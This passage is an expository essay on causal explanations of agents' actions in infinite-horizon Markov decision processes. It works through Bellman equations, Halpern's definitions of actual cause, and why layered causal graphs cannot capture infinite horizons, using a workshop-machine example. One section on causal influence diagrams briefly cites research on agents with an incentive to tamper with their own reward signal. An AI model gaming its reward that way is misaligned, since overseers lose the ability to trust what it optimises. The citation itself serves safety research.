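# Infinite-horizon Markov decision processes and the difficulty of explaining them causally

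## Decision processes, causal models and what it means to explain an action

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it cannot fully predict. At each step the agent observes the state of the world, picks an action and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. MDPs are a standard tool in automated planning and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from rewards. Many of the problems they describe have an infinite horizon, meaning there is no last step.

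People who work with such agents often want to know why an agent acted as it did. They can answer this causally by writing down what depends on what, changing something, and seeing whether the action changes too. The usual tools for this assume finitely many variables and no loops, and an infinite-horizon MDP tends to violate one assumption or the other.

### The decision process

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, d, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is a finite set of states and $A$ a finite set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the expected immediate reward for that step. The start distribution $d$ gives the probability of beginning in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0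 \le \gamma < 1$, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. A state may consist of several features, such as a robot's position and the time until its next failure.

The Markov assumption is that the present state is enough to predict what happens next, without the earlier history. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates this as a finite set of state variables being statistically sufficient to summarize the history. Whether the assumption holds depends on which variables the state includes. If a machine breaks down because of last week's wear, the model is Markov only if the state includes that wear.

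A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy picks the action from the state alone, whatever the time. Once the agent follows a policy, events take some particular course, and that course has a return. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the joint behavior of several agents, has the usual formula for the return from time $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

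The sum has infinitely many terms but stays finite, because if no reward exceeds $r_{max}$ in size, the return cannot exceed $r_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. The value of a state is the return one should expect from it, averaged over the chances. Under the best policy, values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')]$$

Take a workshop machine that is either working or broken. While it works, the agent can run it gently (reward 6, and the machine is sure to keep working) or hard (reward 10, but half the time the machine breaks). A broken machine leaves only one action, a repair with reward −14, after which the machine works again. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the Bellman equation comes down to two lines:

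$$V(\text{working}) = \max\{6 + 0.9 \cdot 60,\;\; 10 + 0.9\,(0.5 \cdot 60 + 0.5 \cdot 40)\} = \max\{60, 55\} = 60$$

$$V(\text{broken}) = -14 + 0.9 \cdot 60 = 40$$

So the best policy is to run the machine gently. The same 60 appears on both sides of the first line because the value of a working machine depends on itself. This circularity is not a problem mathematically, since for $\gamma$ below 1 exactly one set of values satisfies the equation, but it is much more of a problem for a causal model.

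Other kinds of MDP differ from this discounted, infinite-horizon one in ways that matter for explanation. In a finite-horizon problem, the agent acts for $H$ steps and then stops, and the best action can depend on how many steps remain. With one step left, the agent should run the machine hard, because this earns 10 rather than 6 and the problem ends before any repair. With two steps left, it should run the machine gently, for a return of 15 rather than 8.2. A stationary policy cannot express this dependence on the steps remaining. In the discounted infinite-horizon problem, a stationary policy is good enough because the agent faces the same future every time it returns to a state.

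An average-reward problem also runs forever, but without discounting. The objective is the long-run average reward per step, which is 6 for gentle running and 2 for hard running. Hard running averages two shifts of work for every repair, giving (10 + 10 − 14) / 3 = 2. A single loss, however large, does not affect this long-run average.

Episodic problems end when the agent reaches a terminal state. Suppose the workshop scraps a broken machine instead of repairing it. Under hard running the machine lasts two shifts on average, but the chance that it survives $n$ shifts is $0.5^n$, which is never zero. The episode is practically certain to end, but it has no maximum length, so not every episodic problem has a finite horizon. The layered-graph method of Nashed and colleagues, which traces an action to rewards, transition probabilities or values, is guaranteed to be exact only when episodes have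 a maximum length.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables together with equations that compute some of them from others. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) splits the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, each of which has its own equation. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. The equations work like assignments in a computer program, so $X = U + Y$ computes $X$ from $U$ and $Y$ but doesn't imply that $Y$ is computed from $X - U$.

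This direction makes interventions possible. An intervention on $X$ replaces the equation for $X$ with $X = x$ and leaves all the other equations unchanged. It can change variables downstream of $X$ but not those upstream. The causal graph represents the equations with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it.

Halpern assumes here that there are finitely many endogenous variables and that they can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. Each context then has exactly one solution, which can be found by computing the variables in that order. The equations are deterministic, but Peters and Halpern (2021) point out in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* that putting a probability distribution on the contexts makes the model probabilistic.

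The modeler also has to decide which variables belong in the context, and this limits the possible answers because only endogenous variables can be causes. Nashed and colleagues give the example of a house fire. Without oxygen there would have been no fire, but hardly anyone wants oxygen given as the cause, so the modeler may move it to the context. Nashed and colleagues also put the discount factor in the context when they model an agent's reasoning about rewards and probabilities.

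### Actual causes and responsibility

Explaining a particular action calls for claims about what caused it in that case, which philosophers call claims of actual causation. "This man's smoking caused his cancer" is a claim of this kind, while "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general causal claim.

The obvious test for causation, which lawyers use, is to ask whether a smoker would have fallen ill if he had not smoked. The test fails when another cause would have produced the same effect. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without her throw. Most people would still say that Suzy's throw, not Billy's, was the cause.

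Halpern's modified definition handles this with three conditions. A setting $X = x$ of one or more variables is an actual cause of an event $\varphi$, in a given model and context, if:

- AC1: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both in fact hold.
- AC2: there are other values $x'$ for $X$, and a (possibly empty) set $W$ of variables, such that setting $X$ to $x'$ while freezing $W$ at its actual values makes $\varphi$ false.
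- AC3: $X$ is minimal, so that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

In the bottle example, the model needs a variable for each throw, one for each hit, and one for the shattering. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. If we intervene so that Suzy doesn't throw, and freeze nothing else, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. But Billy's rock in fact missed, so AC2 allows us to freeze "Billy hits" at "no". The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock actually hit, and the bottle would shatter without his throw whichever variables $W$ we froze at their actual values.

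AC3 keeps irrelevant facts out of causes. Without it, Suzy's throwing and sneezing would together count as a cause. The condition presupposes that a minimal cause exists, but Peters and Halpern show that there may not be one when there are infinitely many variables.

Nashed and colleagues instead use the 2005 version of the definition, which lets $W$ take values it did not actually have. As long as $X$ keeps its actual value, $\varphi$ must still hold under those changes or any part of them. They call a set that passes this test a weak cause, and a minimal weak cause an actual cause.

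The workshop machine illustrates the difference. We can treat the agent's whole calculation as one equation that takes in rewards and probabilities and gives an action, although this only hides the loop in the Bellman equation and doesn't remove it. Suppose that the reward for hard running could have been 12 instead of 10, that the chance of breaking could have been 0.3 instead of 0.5, and that everything else was fixed. Running the machine hard once, and gently from then on, would be worth 57 with the higher reward alone, 58.6 with the lower risk alone and 60.6 with both. Gentle running is worth 60, so it would take both changes to make running the machine hard the better choice.

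Under the 2005 version, the reward of 10 is still a cause of the gentle running, because the choice depends on the reward once the risk is set to 0.3. The modified version doesn't allow the risk to be set to 0.3, since it was in fact 0.5. Under that version, the reward and the risk together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the older ones. He also says that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is to show that a definition is useful. So a list of causes for an agent's action always depends on somebody's choice of definition, even when the algorithm that produced the list is exact.

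Causes can also be more or less important. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this by how much else would have to be different before the candidate cause made the difference. The degree of responsibility is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + |W|}$$

where $W$ is the smallest set of other variables that one must change. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter has responsibility 1. If she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. In the workshop, the reward of 10 has responsibility 1/2 for the gentle running, since one other number has to change first.

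This formula applies to the older definitions. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2020) uses the modified definition, which counts variables held fixed as well as variables changed, so scores from different definitions are not comparable. The scores that Nashed and colleagues report differ further from the formula because their algorithm, Mean RESP, averages over many sets $W$ and many alternative values, which can produce a figure like 0.55.

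### Why this action, and why this outcome

Suppose the workshop hands its machine to a less patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.3. This agent runs the machine hard, and it breaks in the first shift. Both the agent's choice to run the machine hard and the breakdown now need explaining.

The agent ran the machine hard because, with $\gamma = 0.3$, the extra 4 points now outweigh a half chance of a costly repair later, as they do whenever $\gamma$ is below 0.4. The machine broke because the agent ran it hard and the shift went badly. One can write the breakdown as a separate small SCM, in which the machine breaks if the agent runs it hard and the shift goes badly. Hard running then passes even the plain but-for test as a cause of the breakdown, although it had only a half chance of doing damage.

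The two explanations draw on different facts. If chance had gone the other way, the machine would have survived, but the agent would have made the same choice, because it chose before the outcome. Rewards affect the breakdown only through the action. Once the action is fixed, changing the repair cost has no effect on whether the machine breaks down.

Nashed and colleagues write that their framework explains only why an agent chose an action. Neither it nor the methods they compare it with, they say, can explain why an action with uncertain results had the result it did. A better algorithm wouldn't remove this limitation, because the variables in their model are pieces of the agent's reasoning, such as rewards, probabilities and values, and don't include the luck of a particular shift.

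In ordinary speech, someone who asks why an agent took an action usually has an alternative in mind. A passenger whose self-driving car has been stopped behind a truck for a long time wants to know why it is waiting instead of overtaking. Nashed and colleagues call the waiting the fact and the overtaking the foil. An explanation system has to work out the fact and the foil, find the causes, choose which of them to mention, and put them into words. Their theory mostly concerns finding the causes.

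### Four kinds of answer

Even with the question settled there is more than one kind of cause to look for. Nashed and colleagues sort answers by the part of the MDP they come from: state features (F), rewards (R), transition probabilities (T), and future states or values (V). For the original, patient agent, who runs the machine gently, the answers look like this:

| Kind of answer | Why the agent ran the machine gently | When it would have acted otherwise |
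|---|---|---|
| State features (F) | The machine was working | If broken, the agent would have repaired it |
| Rewards (R) | Hard running brings only 10 | Above 15, it would have run the machine hard |
| Transition probabilities (T) | Hard running breaks the machine half the time | Below 2/9, it would have run the machine hard |
| Future states or values (V) | A broken machine is worth only 40 | Above about 51, it would have run the machine hard |

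An explanation based on state features considers the agent in a different state but keeps its model of the world the same. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022) stress in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, an earlier version of the framework, that the policy also stays fixed, so changing the state only changes which entry of the policy applies. An explanation based on rewards or probabilities keeps the state the same but changes the model, so the agent has to work out its policy again.

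Answers based on values are more awkward because a state's value can't be changed on its own without contradicting the Bellman equation. The table's last row supposes that a broken machine is worth more than 51, but the equation fixes its value at 40 as long as the repair costs 14 and a working machine is worth 60. Nashed and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat such answers as inherently approximate. For these answers, they drop the formal definition of cause and rank future states by how much they contribute to the present value.

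The table has no row for the discount factor, which is a gap. The agent ran the machine hard because it was impatient, but a framework that puts $\gamma$ in the context cannot count impatience as a cause. One could make $\gamma$ endogenous, though this would require a larger model.

Most earlier methods supply only one kind of answer. Among the methods that *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, Khan and colleagues' looks for the smallest number of template sentences sufficient to explain an action, and Madumal and colleagues' adds actions to an SCM. In Nashed and colleagues' comparison, Khan's method covers only rewards, Madumal's covers state features and rewards, and Mean RESP covers all four kinds.

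Their case study illustrates how far explanations of the same move in the same situation can diverge. A robot on a grid heads for one of four goals while tracking the time left until it breaks down, and at one square it goes left. Applied to rewards, Mean RESP returns the rewards at goal 3 (responsibility 0.55) and goal 1 (0.30). Applied to transition probabilities, it returns those for going right (responsibility 0.66) and going left (0.56). The search over future states identifies the routes to goal 1 as the most influential, even though going left most likely leads to goal 2 (probability 0.6).

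The rewards at goals 2 and 4 do not appear as causes because the study keeps every reward between −100 and 100, and no change to either one within those limits alters the action. With wider limits, the list of causes might have been longer, so what counts as a cause of the action depends on the range of values the modeler allows.

In a variant of the same scene, the robot earns 2 points for each repair instead of losing 1. It still goes left, but the reward at goal 3 is now the only cause, because the robot can collect the repair reward again and again and will never visit goals 1 and 4. Nashed and colleagues observe that an explanation like this can reveal a badly specified objective, which the move left alone would not reveal.

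## Two causal graphs: the course of events and the agent's calculation

The workshop machine's breakdown and the agent's decision to run it hard had different causes, which belong in different causal graphs. The event graph contains the states, actions and rewards that occur, in order of time. The calculation graph contains the quantities the agent uses to work out its choice, namely rewards, transition probabilities and the values of states. An infinite horizon complicates both graphs, but it complicates the calculation graph much more.

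Nashed and colleagues make much the same distinction when they compare their framework with work by Triantafyllou and colleagues, whose causal models contain the observations and rewards that occur while agents carry out their policies. Counterfactuals in those models concern other actions the agents might have taken, whereas counterfactuals in the framework of Nashed and colleagues concern other inputs to the computation that produced the policy.

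### The event graph

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, write the course of events in an MDP as an SCM with two equations for each step. With $N_t$ for the noise in the action, they are:

$$S_{t+1} = g_S(S_t, A_t, U_t), \qquad A_t = g_A(S_t, N_t)$$

The next state is a function $g_S$ of the present state, the action and an exogenous noise variable $U_t$. The action depends on the state and, if the policy is random, on a second noise variable $N_t$. In the workshop, $U_t$ is whether the shift goes well or badly. The machine is broken at step $t+1$ if it was working at step $t$, the agent ran it hard and the shift went badly. Otherwise it works. Tsirtsis and colleagues, citing Buesing and colleagues, note that one can always choose $g_S$ and the noise so that the SCM reproduces the transition probabilities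 of the MDP.

Their model stops after $T$ steps. Without a last step, the graph has infinitely many variables, but each still has a finite history. The state at step 3 has six endogenous ancestors, namely the three earlier states and the three earlier actions. The state at step $t$ has $2t$, and later steps don't add any.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, give two conditions under which an infinite SCM behaves like a finite one. The dependencies must be well-founded, meaning that tracing back from any variable through its parents always ends, and each variable must have finitely many parents (local finiteness). Both conditions hold exactly when one can list the variables so that each comes after all its parents and has only finitely many variables before it. For the event graph, $S_0, A_0, R_0, S_1, A_1, R_1, \ldots$ is such a list. Ibeling and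 Icard state that a model that meets both conditions has exactly one solution for each setting of the exogenous variables. The solution remains unique under intervention, because replacing an equation with a constant removes arrows and adds none.

This good behavior depends on time having discrete steps and a first step. In continuous time, the state at time 1 depends on the state at 1/2, which depends on the state at 1/4, and so on without end. Peters and Halpern point out that dependencies in a continuous dynamical system are therefore not well-founded, even though every arrow runs forward in time.

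The return depends on every reward, so it has infinitely many parents in the event graph. The dependencies are still well-founded, because any chain leading back from the return goes to a particular reward and from there reaches the start in finitely many steps. The return therefore has a definite value. But it has no place in the list, and someone who computed the variables one after another would never reach it.

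They would get close, though, because once the first $n$ rewards are known, the rest can change the return by at most $\gamma^n r_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. In the workshop, where no reward exceeds 14 in size and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first 50 rewards fix the return to within about 0.7. Some other summaries of the whole course can't be approximated this way. For example, we learn nothing from the first 50 steps, or even the first million, about whether the machine breaks infinitely often.

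Computing the return step by step, as $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, gives each return two parents instead of infinitely many. But $G_0$ then depends on $G_1$, which depends on $G_2$, and so on forever, so the causal chain has no beginning. The agent's calculation has this kind of chain.

### The calculation graph

The event graph has an equation for the agent's action, but it takes the policy as given. We can use it to explain that the agent ran the machine gently because the machine was working, but not why the policy prescribes gentle running for a working machine, since the graph doesn't show how the policy was computed.

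In the 2022 version of the layered-graph framework, Nashed and colleagues model this computation with a variable for each reward, transition probability, state value and possible policy entry ("in state $s$, take action $a$"). Constants set the rewards and probabilities, the Bellman equation gives the values, and the values determine the policy.

In the workshop example, $V(\text{working})$ has an arrow to itself, because a machine that the agent runs gently will be working next shift. It also has an arrow from $V(\text{broken})$, because running the machine hard might break it. $V(\text{broken})$ has an arrow from $V(\text{working})$, because a repaired machine works. These two values therefore form two loops, one from $V(\text{working})$ to itself and one that passes through both values.

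The arrows also run against the order of events. A machine works first and breaks later, but in the calculation the value of a broken machine comes before the value of a working one. Nashed and colleagues describe the influence as flowing from the horizon back in time to the present. This isn't backward causation, because the agent works out $V(\text{broken})$ before it acts, and the value is 40 even if the machine never breaks.

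Loops can also make the graph ambiguous. Nashed and colleagues build causal graphs with a general-purpose algorithm that takes a set of equations and pairs each one with a variable it contains. The equation's other variables become that variable's parents. Both of the workshop's Bellman equations contain both values, so the algorithm can pair them in two ways. One pairing correctly makes the cost of a repair a parent of $V(\text{broken})$, while the other makes it a parent of $V(\text{working})$. The equations alone don't rule out the second graph, but a modeler can do so by writing them as assignments.

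None of this affects explanations based on state features. For these, Nashed and colleagues use a separate graph with three layers (features, state, action) and a fixed policy. They say this graph allows exact inference when the states are discrete, whatever the structure of the MDP. The horizon matters only when we want to know how the agent arrived at its policy.

### Equations with no starting point

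Giving each state a separate value for each step removes the loops. The value of a working machine at step 0 then depends on the values at step 1, those depend on the values at step 2, and no variable depends on itself. In a finite model, every such chain of dependencies must end, because a chain that never repeats a variable eventually runs out of variables, but in an infinite model the chain can continue forever.

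Peters and Halpern show what can go wrong with a very simple example. Take variables $X_1, X_2, X_3, \ldots$, each either 0 or 1, with the equations

$$X_1 = X_2, \quad X_2 = X_3, \quad X_3 = X_4, \quad \ldots$$

The equations contain no loop, but they have two solutions, one in which all the variables are 0 and one in which all are 1. This is because each variable copies the next, and none gets its value from anywhere else. If we intervene to set $X_5$ to 1, then $X_1$ to $X_4$ must also be 1, but everything from $X_6$ onwards can still be all 0 or all 1. Peters and Halpern trace the problem to the lack of well-foundedness, and they respond with generalized models that specify the results of interventions directly.

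The Bellman equation has the same defect when we write it once per step. Suppose an agent receives the same reward $r$ at every step, so that

$$V_t = r + \gamma V_{t+1}$$

for $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, with $0 < \gamma < 1$. The intended solution is $V_t = r/(1-\gamma)$ at every step. But for any number $c$,

$$V_t = \frac{r}{1-\gamma} + c\,\gamma^{-t}$$

is also a solution. To check this, put the formula for $V_{t+1}$ into the right-hand side:

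$$r + \gamma\left(\frac{r}{1-\gamma} + c\,\gamma^{-(t+1)}\right) = \frac{r}{1-\gamma} + c\,\gamma^{-t}$$

There are no others, because the difference between any two solutions must grow by a factor of exactly $1/\gamma$ at each step.

Under gentle running, $r = 6$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. With $c = 0$ the machine is worth 60 at every step. With $c = 1$ it is worth 61 at step 0, about 61.1 at step 1 and about 254 at step 50. In both cases, each value is correct if the value at the next step is. But with $c = 1$ the machine's supposed worth always depends on a still higher worth later, and the amount above 60 never comes from any reward.

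Boundedness rules this out. Values have the same limit as returns, $r_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, and any nonzero $c$ eventually violates it. But boundedness is a condition on the whole infinite sequence. It isn't one of the structural equations, and one can't check it at any single step. The ordinary Bellman equation, with one value per state, avoids the problem because a finite list of numbers is always bounded, and its solution is unique because the equation defines a contraction.

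The ambiguity doesn't affect what the agent does in the workshop, because the extra solutions add the same amount to the values of a working and a broken machine, so gentle running stays ahead of hard running by the same margin. In other problems, the ambiguity can change the agent's choice. Suppose that at step 0 the workshop has to buy one of two machines that never break, one earning 6 per shift and the other 5. They are worth 60 and 50, so the workshop should buy the better machine. But the equations also permit a value of 60 for the better machine and $50 + 20 \cdot 0.9^{-t}$ for the worse one. Under this solution, the worse machine is worth about 72 at step 1, so the agent buys it. The step-by-step equations alone therefore don't determine the agent's choice.

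### Why a finite layered graph cannot hold the calculation

In the 2022 version, Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that their two main algorithms can't represent infinite-horizon problems. The reason lies in the layered causal graph itself, and we can set it out in four premises:

1. A layered causal graph has finitely many layers, and every arrow leads from one layer to the next.
2. To find the agent's action, one starts from variables without incoming arrows, whose values one must already have, and passes values from layer to layer until one reaches the policy.
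3. In an infinite-horizon MDP without a terminal state, the only numbers one has at the outset are the rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. No state's value is among them.
4. The Bellman equation computes each state's value from the value of at least one state that may follow.

By the Bellman equation, each state's value in the graph depends on a value from the layer before, which depends on one from the layer before that, and so on. Because there are finitely many layers, this chain ends at a value in the earliest layer, which has nothing before it. If we supply this value from outside, it is a terminal value and we have a different, finite-horizon problem. If we compute it from a later layer, the graph has a loop. If we keep adding layers, the graph is infinite and the computation has no starting point.

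A finite horizon solves the problem by making the last values known. With two shifts left in the workshop, every value after the second shift is 0, because nothing follows. With one shift left, a working machine is worth 10 and a broken one −14, and these values give two-shift returns of 15 for gentle running and 8.2 for hard running. Nashed and colleagues prove that this is always possible. They label each state with the step at which the agent reaches it, so that "working after one shift" and "working after two shifts" become different states, and they merge duplicates within the same step. The resulting graph has a layer for each step and no loops.

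The premise that each value has to come from later values is the most open to challenge, because an agent can sometimes solve the equations by algebra instead. Under permanent gentle running, $V = 6 + 0.9V$, so $V = 6/(1 - 0.9) = 60$. Under permanent hard running, the two Bellman equations give a working machine a value of about 25.5. An agent could compute both values from the rewards and probabilities and pick the larger. This calculation is finite, has no loops and gives the right action. It would also work for any finite MDP, since there are finitely many stationary policies, although ten states with four actions each allow about a million.

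So a finite layered graph can lead from rewards and probabilities to the correct action, but it can't contain the states' values as variables that depend on one another as they do in the Bellman equation. The solved version calculates the value of a working machine without using the value of a broken one. We can still ask what the agent would have done if repairs had been cheaper, but not if a broken machine had been worth more.

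Similarly, the computer that runs the agent performs only finitely many operations. Suppose it starts with a guess for each value and applies the Bellman equation 200 times. These operations form a layered graph, with the guesses in the earliest layer. The graph records exactly what the computer did, but it only approximates the infinite-horizon problem, because it is identical to the graph of a 200-step problem with the guesses as terminal values.

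### Finite states, random stopping and episodes that end

A problem with two states needs an infinite graph only if we rule out loops. But having finitely many states makes loops unavoidable in a finite graph of an infinite-horizon problem. In an MDP with $n$ states, any course of $n$ steps makes $n+1$ visits to states, counting the one at the start, so it must visit at least one state twice. That state's value then depends on itself. Loops can be avoided only if every course reaches a terminal state before any state can recur, as in a board game where each move uses up a piece. But such a game has a maximum length, so its horizon is finite.

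A subtler objection is that discounted problems seem to be finite ones, because the discount factor can be read as the probability that the process continues after each step. When $\gamma = 0.9$, we could leave rewards undiscounted and suppose instead that the process ends with probability 0.1 after each step. A reward $k$ steps away then counts only if the process lasts that long, which has probability $0.9^k$, so every policy has the same expected return as under discounting. Such a process lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, or 10 in this case.

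They are finite on average, but they have no maximum length. The chance of lasting more than 50 steps is about 0.5%, and the chance of lasting more than 100 is about 1 in 38,000. However long the process has lasted, the agent can expect another 10 steps on average, so it is always in the same position as at the start. In the calculation graph, random stopping adds a terminal state with value 0, and the equation for gentle running becomes

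$$V(\text{working}) = 6 + 0.9 \cdot V(\text{working}) + 0.1 \cdot 0$$

There is now a known value in the graph, which there wasn't before. But the loop is still there.

Random stopping helps with the event graph. If the process stops after seven steps, the return is the sum of seven rewards, and one can list everything that contributed to it. But the agent had to choose before it knew when the process would stop, so its calculation had to allow for every possible length.

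Episodic problems are similar. In the workshop that scraps broken machines, hard running ends the episode with probability one. It is tempting to conclude that the infinite course, in which the machine never breaks, can be ignored because it has probability zero. But ignoring it doesn't give the calculation a last step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a value of 0 for a scrapped machine, a working one is worth

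$$V(\text{working}) = 10 + 0.9 \cdot 0.5 \cdot V(\text{working})$$

which comes to about 18.2 and still has $V(\text{working})$ on both sides. The objection also overlooks that whether an episode ends can depend on the policy. Under gentle running the machine never breaks and the episode never ends. The agent has to compare the two policies, so it has to consider an endless course even if it ends up choosing hard running.

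### Causal influence diagrams

Researchers who study agents' incentives have their own graphs for decision problems, called causal influence diagrams. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines one as a directed graph without loops that has three kinds of node: decisions, utilities (what the agent tries to maximize) and everything else. Arrows into a decision represent what the agent knows when it decides. Researchers use the diagrams, among other things, to find out whether an agent could gain by tampering with its own reward signal.

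The early framework in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) covered problems with a single action. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues diagram repeated decisions, with a state and a reward at every step and a decision at every step except the last. Their example has three steps to keep the diagram readable. They assume a finite episode length "to avoid measure-theoretic subtleties" and argue that this isn't particularly restrictive, since the length can be very large.

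This seems right for their purposes. These diagrams are event graphs with the decisions left open, and their arrows run forward in time. The test for incentives is whether a path runs from a decision through some variable to a utility, and any such path has finitely many arrows even in an infinite diagram. *MONA* (2025), which proposes training agents to optimize each step for its immediate reward and an approval signal, applies this test to one action at a time. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward up to the last step $T$, while an agent trained with the new method has an incentive to control only the state and rewards that immediately follow its action. The argument traces paths forward from the action, so it would work just as well without a last step.

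But the diagrams don't contain the agent's calculation. Everitt and colleagues specify that the agent maximizes the expected sum of its utilities, but they don't represent how it finds the policy that does so. They also warn that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal (something the agent pursues as a means to reward) is absent, but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. So a path from an action to a later reward doesn't explain why the agent took that action.

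Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend this family of models to repeated decisions by taking a loop-free diagram of one period, adding a discount variable and repeating the diagram. They introduce the idea with a consumer who lives for two periods. What she spends in the first period determines her savings, which determine what she has in the second. To find the best plan, though, one starts with the second period, where she should spend everything she has left. This gives the value of entering the second period with any given amount of money, which one then uses to work out how much she should spend in the first. If identical periods repeat forever, there is no last period to start from, and the function that gives the value of next period's money is the same one that has to be found for this period.

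## Actual causes among infinitely many variables

Even without a last step, the event graph has exactly one solution for each context and intervention. Every counterfactual question therefore has a definite answer, and conditions AC1 and AC2 of Halpern's definition of actual cause work as they do in a finite model. The problem is AC3, the minimality condition. When a finite set passes AC2, so that changing it undoes the event, we can remove members until we reach a minimal set that still passes. With an infinite set, we may be able to keep removing members forever without reaching one.

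### An event without a minimal cause

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, give an example in which this happens. The variables are $X_0, X_1, X_2, \ldots$ and $Y$, each either 0 or 1, and $Y$ is 1 exactly when infinitely many of the $X_i$ are 1. In fact all of them are 1, so $Y = 1$. What caused this? (We can ignore the trivial answer that $Y = 1$ caused itself.)

Halpern and Pearl use the 2005 version of the definition, which lets us give other variables values they did not have.

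Suppose first that the candidate cause is a finite set, say $X_0$ to $X_9$. Setting these ten to 0 leaves infinitely many others at 1, so to get $Y = 0$ we also have to set all but finitely many of the others to 0. But if we then restore the ten to 1, there are still only finitely many 1s, and $Y$ is still 0. The definition requires $Y = 1$ here, so the ten variables are not a cause. The same argument applies to any finite set.

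Now suppose the candidate cause is an infinite set, such as all the even-numbered variables, and we set the odd-numbered ones to 0. $Y$ is then 0 if we also set the even-numbered variables to 0, and 1 if we leave them alone, so the candidate satisfies AC2. It still satisfies AC2 if we remove $X_0$, or both $X_0$ and $X_2$, and so on. We can remove the first member of any infinite set that satisfies AC2 and the remaining set will still satisfy it, so no such set is minimal, and $Y = 1$ has no cause.

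Halpern's modified definition fails too, though different sets satisfy AC2. Freezing other variables doesn't help, because their actual values are all 1. Setting a group of variables to 0 makes $Y = 0$ only if the group contains all but finitely many of them. The set of even-numbered variables no longer passes, because the odd-numbered ones stay at 1. The set of all variables from $X_{10}$ onwards passes, but so does the set from $X_{11}$ onwards, and so on, so again there is no minimal set.

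Halpern and Pearl suggest replacing AC3 with a weaker condition:

- AC3′: if a strict subset of $X$ satisfies AC1 and AC2, then some strict subset of that subset does too.

In a finite model, this is equivalent to AC3, because a chain of ever smaller passing sets must end. In an infinite model, it makes every set in an endless chain a cause. So any infinite set of the $X_i$ is a cause of $Y = 1$ under the 2005 version, and any set that leaves out only finitely many of the $X_i$ is a cause under the modified definition.

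Halpern and Pearl call this a reasonable choice but say they don't have enough experience with it to be confident that it is what they want. They have good reason to doubt it. Suppose we add a variable for whether Suzy sneezes, which affects nothing, and consider the set of all the $X_i$ together with the sneeze. Every subset that satisfies AC2 contains infinitely many of the $X_i$ and still satisfies it if we remove one of them. AC3′ therefore holds, and Suzy's sneeze is part of a cause of $Y = 1$, which AC3 was supposed to rule out. We can't fix this by removing every member that is individually unnecessary, because each $X_i$ is as unnecessary as the sneeze.

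### Visiting a charging station infinitely often

The example translates directly into an MDP. A robot moves between a charging station and a warehouse floor. At each step it chooses where to be next, and the move always succeeds. Its policy is to choose the charging station from either place, so it visits the station infinitely often.

The robot's actions correspond to the variables $X_i$. If we send it to the floor at step 5, it misses the station at step 6, but its policy then sends it straight back. To prevent it from visiting the station infinitely often, we have to change all but finitely many of its actions. Any set of changes that achieves this still does so with one change removed, so no such set is minimal. Therefore, although every visit results from the robot's actions, no set of those actions is an actual cause of its visiting infinitely often.

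This is a tail event, meaning that no change to finitely many steps can bring it about or prevent it. "The long-run average reward is at least 6" is another. But changing one action can change more than one step. Suppose that at step 0 the robot could have driven down a stairwell from which it can't return. That one action would have changed every later step, so avoiding the stairs is a minimal cause of the infinitely many visits. Whether a tail event has a minimal cause thus depends on both the event and whether the agent can recover from its mistakes.

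### Why discounted returns have finite causes

The definition works much better for the many agents that maximize a discounted return. Halpern and Pearl don't discuss discounted sums, so this case needs a new argument. The argument uses the modified definition and assumes bounded rewards and finitely many variables per step.

Suppose the actual return is at least $c$, and some counterfactual, perhaps with infinitely many interventions, lowers it to $G' < c$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards.

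1. Since $G'$ is strictly below $c$, there is a gap $c - G' > 0$.
2. Choose a step $H$ late enough that $\gamma^H \Delta/(1-\gamma) < c - G'$.
3. Keep the interventions on the first $H$ rewards and on anything those rewards depend on, and drop all the others. The first $H$ rewards stay as they were in the counterfactual, because causes run forward in time and the context fixes the noise.
4. Each later reward may rise by at most $\Delta$, so the new return is at most
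$$G' + \sum_{t=H}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Delta = G' + \frac{\gamma^H\Delta}{1-\gamma} < c.$$

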